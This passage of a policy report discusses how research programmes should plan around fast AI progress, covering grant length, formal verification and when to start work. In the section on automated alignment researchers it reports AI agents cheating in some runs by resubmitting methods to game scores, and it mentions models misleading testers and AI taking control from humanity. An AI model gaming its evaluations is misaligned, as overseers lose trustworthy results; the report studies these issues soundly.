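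The internet group's results depend least on the models, because nearly everyone in it worked without AI. Researchers can use the group's 6.6% success rate to decide how many people the next trial needs. By a standard calculation, they would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A small trial with newer models would probably be just as inconclusive.

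### What tends to last

Iacono examined how quickly different kinds of findings about AI become outdated, using 40 empirical papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026. The newest model in each had a median age of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40, researchers had tested at least one model that already had a successor in the same family, but they had clearly repeated a test on a successor in only three.

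These figures describe only the 40 papers, not the whole field. Iacono chose the papers for variety, found them with the help of an AI model and classified them alone. The figures still broadly agree with the much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which measured in ECI points instead of days.

Iacono's more useful contribution is a classification of claims by how sensitive they are to new models.

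| Type of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to new models |
|---|---|---|
| What current AI can do | Accuracy, rankings, "AI cannot do this" | High after a major new model |
| How a product behaves | Refusals, speed, cost | High when the company changes the product |
| Error patterns and their causes | Types of failure, effects of prompts | Varies, as a pattern may persist when scores change |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often lower, but depends partly on the model |

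The classification is a proposal, and Iacono has not tested whether it predicts which claims will fail or whether two people would classify the same claims the same way. It fits the METR trial fairly well, but one trial is not enough to confirm it. The trial's 19% slowdown soon became doubtful, while METR still relies on the finding about developers' beliefs.

Findings about institutions can last because organisations often change more slowly than models. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers blamed human bottlenecks in the later stages of development. The percentages will date quickly, but the explanation will hold until people no longer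 have to test and approve the code. Research teams should therefore record who does each step as well as how much software is released.

Datasets can last too, especially those that record what people did. METR published the data from both its trials, so others could reanalyse them. Test questions lose their value sooner because models may train on them. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples to OpenAI's models within a year. A dataset of human performance stays valid even if a model has trained on it, although it may become less relevant as people change how they work.

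Infrastructure lasts best when better models increase the need for it. A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so people will need it more as models write more proofs. Somebody still has to maintain it. Tools that help people write proofs by hand are much more likely to be overtaken.

Theory lasts if it doesn't assume one type of AI system. A theorem about any system that learns from data will still be true of next year's models, although it may be too general to help anyone build or control them. Useful distinctions can also last. In its survey, METR separates the speed of work from its value, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even though the project barely needs one. That distinction will apply to any future tool that speeds up some tasks more than others.

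A programme also leaves behind trained people. Respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months, so skilled people can take up new tools partway through a career. Expertise in one tool may be worth little in three years. The ability to design a fair experiment or spot a wrong answer should stay useful much longer, but this is a judgement, not a survey finding.

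### Three questions to ask before starting

A programme director can ask three questions about any planned output:

- Would anyone still want it if next year's general model could do the task unaided?
- Would it still be true of that model?
- Would better models make it more useful?

For a tool, the second question is whether it would still work with the new model. More models will follow next year's before a three-year programme ends, so its director should ask all three questions again each year.

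A three-year project to build an AI assistant that writes data-analysis code for biologists could be overtaken before it ends. If next year's general model can write the same code, few biologists will want a separate assistant. The assistant would still work if the team kept replacing the model inside it, but each improvement would leave less for the team to add. The project's most lasting output might be a by-product, such as a private collection of biologists' real requests with checked answers, which the team could use to test any later model.

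A project to measure how well people do research tasks without AI keeps its value much better. Researchers will want the results as a comparison even if a model can do every task, and the measurements will remain true because they don't describe a model. Better models should make them more useful, since there will be more systems to compare and fewer people willing to work without AI. METR's second trial suggests that such a project will need to pay participants well. It could still lose its value if AI becomes so normal that people only want to compare AI systems with each other.

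It is unclear whether research on warning signs that a model is misleading its testers will last. People would still want such signs if next year's model could look for them itself, because they would have good reason not to rely on a model to assess its own honesty. Reliable signs would also become more valuable as models become more capable. But nobody can know in advance whether signs found in today's models will appear in the next ones. They might reflect something common to all models trained in similar ways, or something specific to one generation.

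The team could find out early by following Iacono's suggestion to choose a small set of important cases in advance and rerun them on each major new model. The set should include borderline cases and serious failures, because these are the most likely to change the conclusion. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has shown whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. But if the warning signs disappear in the next model, the team would know within months and could study why, instead of spending the rest of the three years refining them.

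## What long commitments make possible

Datasets, infrastructure and skilled people tend to outlast a generation of models, but they take years to build. Few teams would begin such work with money for only one year. Three to five years of assured support gives them several advantages over a string of short grants.

### What assured support buys

Some work must be done in sequence, so extra staff can't shorten it much. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which aimed to make vehicles far harder to hack, ran in three phases of 18 months each. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, explains that researchers first developed and demonstrated their techniques on vehicles with open software, such as a small quadcopter. Engineers then applied them to vehicles with restricted software, such as a Boeing helicopter.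 AI may speed up parts of such a sequence, but it can't make cells grow faster or produce a test flight's results sooner.

Long commitments also help teams recruit and keep staff. A researcher who leaves a permanent post for a one-year contract takes a much bigger risk than one who leaves for five years of funding. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) cites research in which interruptions in funding made it harder for laboratories to keep skilled staff.

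Building shared infrastructure takes patience because most of the work comes before anyone benefits. Many automated proofs, for example, depend on SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Fisher and colleagues describe a test on a single type of machine in which the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, while the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. Researchers around the world competed each year to make that progress, so it shows the value of sustained effort more than of any one long grant.

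Teams also build up tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down. When a team disbands after a year, its members take much of that skill with them. But planners can overrate tacit skill as a barrier, as Hong and colleagues did with cell culture.

### Why a funder might tolerate early failure

The best-known formal argument for long commitments is that they give researchers the freedom to fail. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a team that works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The team can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, *p*, or a new method whose true chance of success is unknown. The new method's expected chance of success, *n*, is initially lower than *p*, but a success in the first period raises it to *s*, which is higher than *p*.

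The sensible way to explore is to try the new method first, keep it if it works and go back to the conventional one if it doesn't. On average, this produces at least as many successes as using the conventional method twice if:

*n* ≥ *p* − *p*(*s* − *p*) / (1 + *s* − *p*)

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success with a new method would raise the new method's expected chance of working to 80%. The team tries the new method for one period, keeps using it if it succeeds, and otherwise returns to the conventional method. If the team has only one period, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 50%. With two periods, the threshold falls to about 38%, and with five, to about 23%, because the team has longer to benefit from what it learns.

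A funder can't see which method a team uses or how hard the team works. If the funder rewards early success, the team will prefer the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed early. Manso shows that the best contract for exploration pays nothing for a success in the first period and rewards a team that succeeds twice. A team that fails and then succeeds earns more than one that succeeds and then fails. When the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the funder may do best to pay for early failure, because failure is then a stronger sign that the team tried the new method.

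A series of short contracts can't do this as well, and sometimes can't do it at all. If a funder must settle payment after each period, rewarding success encourages the team to use the conventional method, and rewarding failure encourages it to do nothing. Threatening to end the contract discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive. The funder may therefore do better by promising in advance to keep a team that it would later prefer to drop. Manso also finds that timely feedback is essential, even when the funder tolerates failure.

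Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) tested pay schemes in a laboratory. Participants whose scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy, than those on fixed wages or standard performance pay.

However, Manso assumes that the conventional method never improves, which is a poor fit for research on frontier AI. Suppose general AI progress raises the conventional method's chance of success from 50% to 80% by the second period. A team that had succeeded with the new method would then gain nothing by keeping it, and its early sacrifice would have been wasted. A long commitment to a new method is worthwhile only if the method's advantage lasts through the next few AI models.

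### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

The main test of these ideas outside the laboratory comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of American scientists. One group had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that chooses "people, not projects". The other relied mainly on grants for specific projects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's largest funder of biomedical research.

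HHMI usually appoints investigators for five years and gives them detailed feedback. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it funds the scientist for two more years while they look for other support. NIH grants typically last three to five years, and their reviewers are less forgiving of failure at renewal.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They excluded people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators in their publications, NIH funding and other characteristics, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

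| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's weakest earlier paper | about 35% more |

The last figure comes from a simpler comparison between scientists, but it's the most interesting. The scientists HHMI funded had more successes and more failures, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to become stars, those people should have produced fewer weak papers.

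HHMI's renewal decisions also closely resembled Manso's contract. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining appointments at the second. A scientist's recent publications predicted the second decision but not the first.

Selection is still a serious problem. Before their appointments, HHMI investigators already averaged 8.5 papers among the 1% most cited, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting adjusts for differences that researchers can measure, but it can't rule out that HHMI's judges recognised people who were about to attempt something ambitious anyway. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The study is good evidence that HHMI's whole package helps, at least among elite scientists, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the length of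 the appointment.

For three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was about the same. HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the scheme at 36 months, the length of UCLA's expMath contract, would have concluded that it made no difference.

### How long a grant should be

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length by asking researchers about hypothetical grants. They emailed about 132,000 professors at around 150 American institutions and analysed 4,175 responses. Each respondent considered a grant with a random value between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between two and ten years, and chose the two most important changes it would let them make to their research.

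Longer grants made professors less likely to prioritise speed. They also made riskier projects more attractive, but only to professors with tenure. Those without it may face a decision about their jobs long before a risky project produces results, however long the grant is. But lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15–30% would change the share of researchers choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

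In a second exercise, professors said they would give up an average of about $57,000 in funding, or 7% of a typical grant in the exercise, for each extra year. That suggests most of them considered money much scarcer than time.

Only about 3% of the professors contacted completed the survey, and because the grants were imaginary, respondents didn't have to make a real choice. The survey also left out many of the people for whom grant length probably matters most, such as software engineers and postdoctoral researchers. They may lose their jobs when a grant ends, whereas tenured professors can wait for the next one.

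Existing grants provide little evidence about the best grant length, because funders rarely try unusual ones. Of about 222,000 American grants recorded from 2000 to 2012, hardly any lasted longer than six years. Myers and Tham describe useful natural experiments as "virtually non-existent". Three to five years is therefore better understood as a convention than as a proven optimum, and there is even less evidence about the best length in a field that changes as fast as AI.

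### A verified kernel that gained value

The slow work of formally verifying seL4 has become more useful as AI has advanced. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a written specification. seL4's developers published the central proof in 2009, covering about 10,000 lines of code and guaranteeing that the kernel always behaves as its specification predicts. Later proofs showed that a program running on a properly configured seL4 system can't change another program's data without permission.

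HACMS gave researchers the time and money to try this on aircraft. The air team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. That figure probably excludes much of the earlier work on the kernel. On the quadcopter alone, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

DARPA began the programme by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the vehicles, with access to their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by 2013 they had compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

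Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer using the programme's tools. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they used seL4 to divide the computer into two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera software on Linux, an ordinary operating system. In February 2017 the red team attacked again during a flight with people on board. The organisers gave the team full control of the camera partition, but the team couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight.

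DARPA claims that nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but the security guarantee has limits. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't physically reach it, and they didn't try to prevent radio jamming. Their argument for the security of the whole system was also partly informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens the HACMS approach when engineers use it alone.

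AI has strengthened the case for this kind of protection. Fisher and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that turning a software bug into a working attack takes skills that most people lack. AI models that can find and exploit bugs make those skills much easier to obtain, which is probably the main reason for the renewed interest in formal verification. A correct proof rules out certain bugs no matter how skilled or numerous the attackers are. AI could also reduce the effort of writing proofs, which has always been the main obstacle to verifying more software.

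seL4 is still only one case, and it is well known because it worked. A fair assessment of slow research would also count the long verification projects that nobody ended up using.

### What long commitments cost

The most obvious drawback is that committed money can't be moved to other work. Suppose a programme director commits £18 million of a £20 million budget to three-year contracts, and new models make half the projects obsolete after a year. If spending is spread evenly across projects and years, about £6 million is still committed to work that nobody needs, and the director has only £2 million for anything new.

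Staff can't always move to new work. If a team hires a specialist for three years and drops the specialist's method after one, it has to retrain that person, pay for two years of work it no longer wants, or break its promise, which makes its later promises less credible. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, less than a year after giving it a four-year goal.

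People also become attached to projects they have already invested in. A director who has defended a method for two years may keep funding it to avoid admitting a mistake. This can be hard to distinguish from justified patience, because in Manso's model funders have a good reason to continue some failing projects. A funder can make the difference clearer by deciding at the start how long it will tolerate failure. HHMI does roughly this with a lenient first review and a stricter second one.

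### People, problems and methods

Despite these costs, a funder can combine commitment with adaptability by committing to some parts of a programme and leaving others open.

| Funding | People | Problem | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI appointment | Usually five years | Chosen by the scientist | Chosen by the scientist |
| Typical NIH project grant | Three to five years | Set in the proposal | Largely set in the proposal |
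| HACMS air team | Four and a half years | Fixed | Formal methods, with a changing set of tools |

A long commitment to particular researchers can make their work more adaptable. HHMI investigators changed topics more than the prize winners did, and researchers with secure jobs can admit that a method has failed without risking their employment. NIH grants sometimes allowed this flexibility unintentionally. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and the work later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. His case may be unrepresentative, since scientists who ignore good advice and fail rarely become well known.

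Committing to a problem works well if people will still care about it when the programme ends. HACMS kept the same goal throughout, and the red team tested the vehicles at the end of every phase, so the researchers could change their tools and still have their work judged. By January 2014 the quadcopter was flying on a small operating system called eChronos, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. By August 2015 the team had added a second computer that ran seL4 and handled communication and encryption.

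Committing to a method is the riskiest of the three in a fast-moving field, because a better model can make the method obsolete while the people and the problem still matter. But few programmes can avoid it completely. HACMS could change its tools, but it depended entirely on formal methods. People also bring their methods with them, so a team of verification experts will tend to look for problems that verification can solve.

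People who are free to change course may still be slow to do it. When Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former HHMI investigators, some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out. That often meant waiting five years, which is far too long for research that depends on current AI models. A director who gives people long contracts should therefore ask them to justify their methods every few months, and make it clear that they won't lose their jobs for changing a method.

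## Whether to start now or wait for better AI tools

If AI will soon make researchers much faster, a team that starts next year might finish before one that starts today. People studied this problem for computers and spacecraft long before anyone applied it to AI research. In their versions, waiting is often better, mainly because nobody can change equipment after starting.

### Slow computers and slow spacecraft

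In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when astronomers with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a large calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's machine and the astronomers wait *s* months before buying, it finishes after this many months:

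*s* + *N* · 2^(−*s*/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start of a calculation by a month but shortens its running time, because the new machine is faster. Waiting brings the result sooner as long as each month of delay cuts the running time by more than a month. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, that is true only while the calculation would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, on the best machine available. Astronomers with a longer calculation will therefore finish soonest if they start when it would take 26 months. A calculation that would take 41 months today finishes about three months sooner if they wait a year before starting.

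Gottbrath and colleagues' paper is partly a joke, and they admit in a footnote that it took them two days to write, but the problem it describes is real. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites their 26-month rule, describes a parallel computer that astronomers had built for one project. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after they finished, so a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same formula and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

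Kennedy (2006) applied similar reasoning to spacecraft in *Interstellar Travel*. He described an "incentive trap", in which travellers keep putting off their departure because they expect a faster ship to overtake them. He found that there is still a best time to leave, the one that gives the earliest arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his example of a star six light years away. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the journey will take 145 years.

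Kennedy thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by the blog Centauri Dreams, he argued that overall growth combines many related fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total much. This argument is less convincing for AI, since one new model can improve the tools of thousands of research teams in a day. But his advice to plan around the known trend still makes sense, because another model is always a few months away and a director who kept waiting for the next one would never start.

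In both cases the equipment stays the same after the start. The astronomers buy one computer, and Kennedy (2013) notes that voyagers' technology doesn't change once they leave. Most research teams can switch to a better AI model mid-project, which changes the answer to whether they should wait.

### Fixed tools and upgraded tools

Suppose a project would take *W* months at today's speed, and AI doubles the speed of research every *d* months. If the team must keep the tools it starts with, a start after *s* months finishes at:

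*s* + *W* · 2^(−*s*/*d*)

This is the astronomers' formula with a different doubling time. The best wait is (*d*/ln 2) · ln(*W* ln 2/*d*) months, and waiting helps only if *W* is more than about 1.44 times *d*.

If the team upgrades continuously, its speed after *t* months is 2^(*t*/*d*) times today's. Adding up the work done from the start until month *T* gives (*d*/ln 2) · (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1). The project ends when this equals *W*, so a team that starts now finishes at:

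*d* · log₂(1 + *W* ln 2/*d*)

Suppose a project would take 36 months with today's tools, and research speed doubles every 12 months. If the team must keep the tools it starts with, it finishes earliest by waiting 12.7 months to begin, which gives a finish at month 30.0. If it can upgrade during the project, it can start now and finish at month 19.5. The next table gives the results for slower doubling.

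| Research speed doubles every | Best wait with fixed tools | Finish after that wait | Finish if the team starts now and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.7 months | month 30.0 | month 19.5 |
| 18 months | 8.5 months | month 34.5 | month 22.6 |
| 24 months | 1.3 months | month 36.0 | month 24.7 |
| 36 months | no wait | month 36.0 | month 27.3 |

A team that can upgrade its tools never finishes sooner by waiting, because the tools improve whether or not the team is working, and any work it does in the meantime counts towards the result. But waiting can save money. With a 12-month doubling time, a team that starts a year late finishes at month 24.3, about five months later than if it had started immediately, but it pays its staff for 12.3 months instead of 19.5. A funder who doesn't need the result quickly might reasonably accept the delay.

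A director who waits 12.7 months, wrongly believing that the project can't upgrade its tools after it starts, will finish at month 24.7 instead of 19.5. One who starts at once and then can't upgrade will finish at month 36 instead of 30. Either mistake delays the project by five to six months. If AI stops improving, however, the director who waited finishes at month 48.7 and the one who started finishes at month 36. Starting now is therefore safer unless the project really can't upgrade its tools later and there is good evidence that much better ones will arrive soon.

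Some projects are tied to the AI tools they start with. A trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory can't easily switch models halfway, because the results would then mix two different treatments. A team that spends its first year training a specialised system on top of one model may have to repeat much of that work to use a better one. A contract can also tie a team to particular tools by specifying the method. Most teams can change their coding assistant in an afternoon, but they can't change their experimental design that quickly.

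### Work that AI cannot speed up

The calculation so far assumes that AI speeds up everything equally. Suppose instead that 12 of the 36 months go to something AI can't speed up, such as growing cells or following patients for a year. The other 24 months of work speed up as before, with a doubling time of 12 months and continuous upgrades.

| Order of work | Slow part | Part that AI speeds up | Project ends |
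|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part first | months 0 to 12 | months 12 to 21.1 | month 21.1 |
| Slow part last | months 15.1 to 27.1 | months 0 to 15.1 | month 27.1 |
| Both at once, with separate staff | months 0 to 12 | months 0 to 15.1 | month 15.1 |

The slow part takes a year whenever the team does it. The rest takes 15.1 months if the team starts it now and upgrades its tools along the way, but only 9.1 months if it starts a year later, when the tools are twice as fast. Doing the slow part first therefore saves six months without extra staff.

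A project that needs data from people over time should therefore start recruiting and measuring immediately, and leave most of its software and analysis until later. But a team can't always choose the order. It may need software to collect the data, in which case it should write the simplest version that works. Some slow work, such as checking results or getting approval, also has to come last.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's AI now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. If a third of the time a project takes can't be reduced, even infinitely fast AI can make the project only three times as fast. A director can prepare by hiring reviewers early or by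 pursuing results that a computer can check.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

All these figures depend on an illustrative doubling time of 12 months. The time horizon of frontier models doubles about every four months, but a researcher who can delegate tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily finish projects twice as fast. AI companies use their own models more than anyone, so they are the best place to find out how fast research itself is speeding up.

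In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this target a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the planned intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. The 2026 definition specifies what tasks the system can do, so OpenAI could meet it without showing that research had become much faster.

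OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. People still made most of the high-level plans, and more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

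In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall rate of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast. Outsiders can't easily check such statements. METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic had made in February and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

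Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the speed-up from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model where research output depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. AI probably helps less with important code than with routine code, so Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5.

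Research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Kwa cites a rough formula in which overall research speed grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. By this formula, if each researcher produces 2.8 times as much, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement that the speed hadn't doubled. To double it, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

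The table below gives these estimates as doubling times. The first row assumes that the whole gain came in the 18 months to mid-2026. The second uses Kwa's figures for recent growth, in which code output rose from 2.5 to eight times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | Output per researcher doubles every | Overall research speed doubles every |
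|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to mid-2026 | 12 months | 22 months |
| Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 7 months | 13 months |

Research speed could plausibly double every 12 months for work that depends mostly on researchers' time, but that is probably too fast for work that needs a lot of computing power. If overall research speed doubles every 22 months, there is almost no reason to delay a 36-month project, even if it must keep the tools it starts with.

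All four figures could be too optimistic. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that researchers may be producing code they barely need. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task, even though they worked more slowly. Kwa also says some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. But he leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning and writing, which would make the true gain larger.

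An economic model points to faster growth for now and some doubt about whether it will last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI's help with AI research would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any more people or computing power. In their basic model, this happens if:

*a* + *b* · *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when algorithms are 1% more efficient, *b* is the percentage by which it speeds up when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% more efficient. The value of *a* is usually well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. If the total, *a* + *bc*, is below 1, progress gradually slows unless companies keep adding staff and computing power. If it is exactly 1, progress grows at a steady rate.

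Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to pass this threshold. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this effect has been rising. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, 9% a point would double productivity about every seven months. That matches Kwa's figures for early 2026, but it isn't very strong confirmation, because the 9% estimate also relies on what AI companies report about their own engineers.

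Under this model, progress might also come in bursts. Suppose training an AI system takes two computing processes and AI makes only one of them more efficient. The total cost falls quickly at first, but soon almost all of it comes from the other process, and further gains hardly reduce it. A research programme could follow the same pattern, with a rapid speed-up in the first year that fades once only the difficult work is left. A director who expected steady doubling would then be too optimistic about the second and third years.

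### Automated alignment researchers

Research has sped up most so far in work that a computer can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety rules.

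For each of ten behaviours, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code. For all ten behaviours, their top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

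For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The researchers covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea for each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in AI use, and the researchers earned $150.

The contest wasn't equal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test or improve their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score. But even if the agents' true advantage is much smaller, a plan to spend three years testing training methods by hand would be hard to justify.

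People still had to choose the behaviours and check that the benchmarks measured them. That work mattered because when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A director in this field should probably spend the first year on good benchmarks and leave most of the search for methods to later, better agents.

### Ord on the timing of research

Speed is only one reason to wait. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined when people should do work that reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His main argument for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will matter. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem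 anyway.

Ord gives several reasons to do other kinds of work early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it loses less by changing course sooner. People benefit for longer from skills and better organisation if these come early. An hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many stages that must be done in order, though Ord is least sure how much this last reason matters.

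He concludes that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now. These figures are illustrative, and they date from a time when the median expert in the survey he cites gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With 25 years to prepare, it made sense to build up a field first. A three-year programme has far less time to benefit from recruitment, and its director can see the problem more clearly.

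Ord makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives a field credibility. He also credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with an argument for starting direct work early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each person's work will have mattered more. This makes early research a kind of insurance, even if the researchers would be much faster with later tools.

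### Leaving unfinished work for later AI

Some people argue that research is worth starting even if the team cannot hope to finish it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, suggests that AI researchers could take over human research agendas that would otherwise take decades. The more clearly people have defined a problem, the more precisely they can tell an AI what to work on, without relying as much on its judgement. He has in mind mainly theoretical work, such as decision theory and the study of what it means for a system to have goals.

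Several replies accept this but draw different conclusions about what to do now. Nikola Jurkovic argues that researchers should make the agenda credible to the people who run AI companies, because somebody has to decide to give it to an AI. Jurkovic also argues that they should put off projects with a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. John Wentworth doubts that company leaders will matter much, because outsiders can use nearly the best models themselves. Lucas Teixeira replies that the companies own the computing power and might keep most of it for their own research.

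The strongest objection comes from Charbel-Raphaël, who estimates that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He accepts that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but writing it takes time away from policy and the safety of current systems. A flawed agenda could also mislead later AI. He suspects that theorists like the argument for this research because it lets them continue what they were already doing. His factor of ten is a guess, but he seems right to ask what else the researchers could do.

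In the one relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. This is some evidence against the hand-over argument, but all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so they all benefited from earlier human work. The problems also had clear scores and plenty of existing papers. Human guidance might help more in theoretical research, where there is less to read and no benchmark to show whether an idea works.

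The lack of a benchmark also makes it hard to tell whether later AI has done the work correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AIs that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The risk is greatest for vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and unfinished theories involve many of these. Researchers who leave an agenda to later AI should therefore also leave a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A list of test cases, known failures and conditions that a solution must meet could be more useful than another half-finished proof.

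The argument for starting now is much stronger when the data takes years to collect. Another reply to Vladimir_Nesov gives the example of research on ageing. AI may eventually analyse the data far better than people can, but it can't collect measurements that nobody took at the time. The same reasoning supports putting the slow part of a project first, except that here the team no longer has to do the analysis itself.

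### When people should start and money should wait

The best start date also depends on when AI takes over AI research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares how much good the same effort would do if this happened by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each case is.

Forethought finds that the best timing differs for researchers and funders trying to prevent AI systems from taking control from humanity. Researchers who can start immediately probably do most good by preparing for the early date, when there will be too little time to train others. Funders probably do most good by preparing for 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. They could also spend the money they keep on AI systems that do research, if those become good and safe enough to use.

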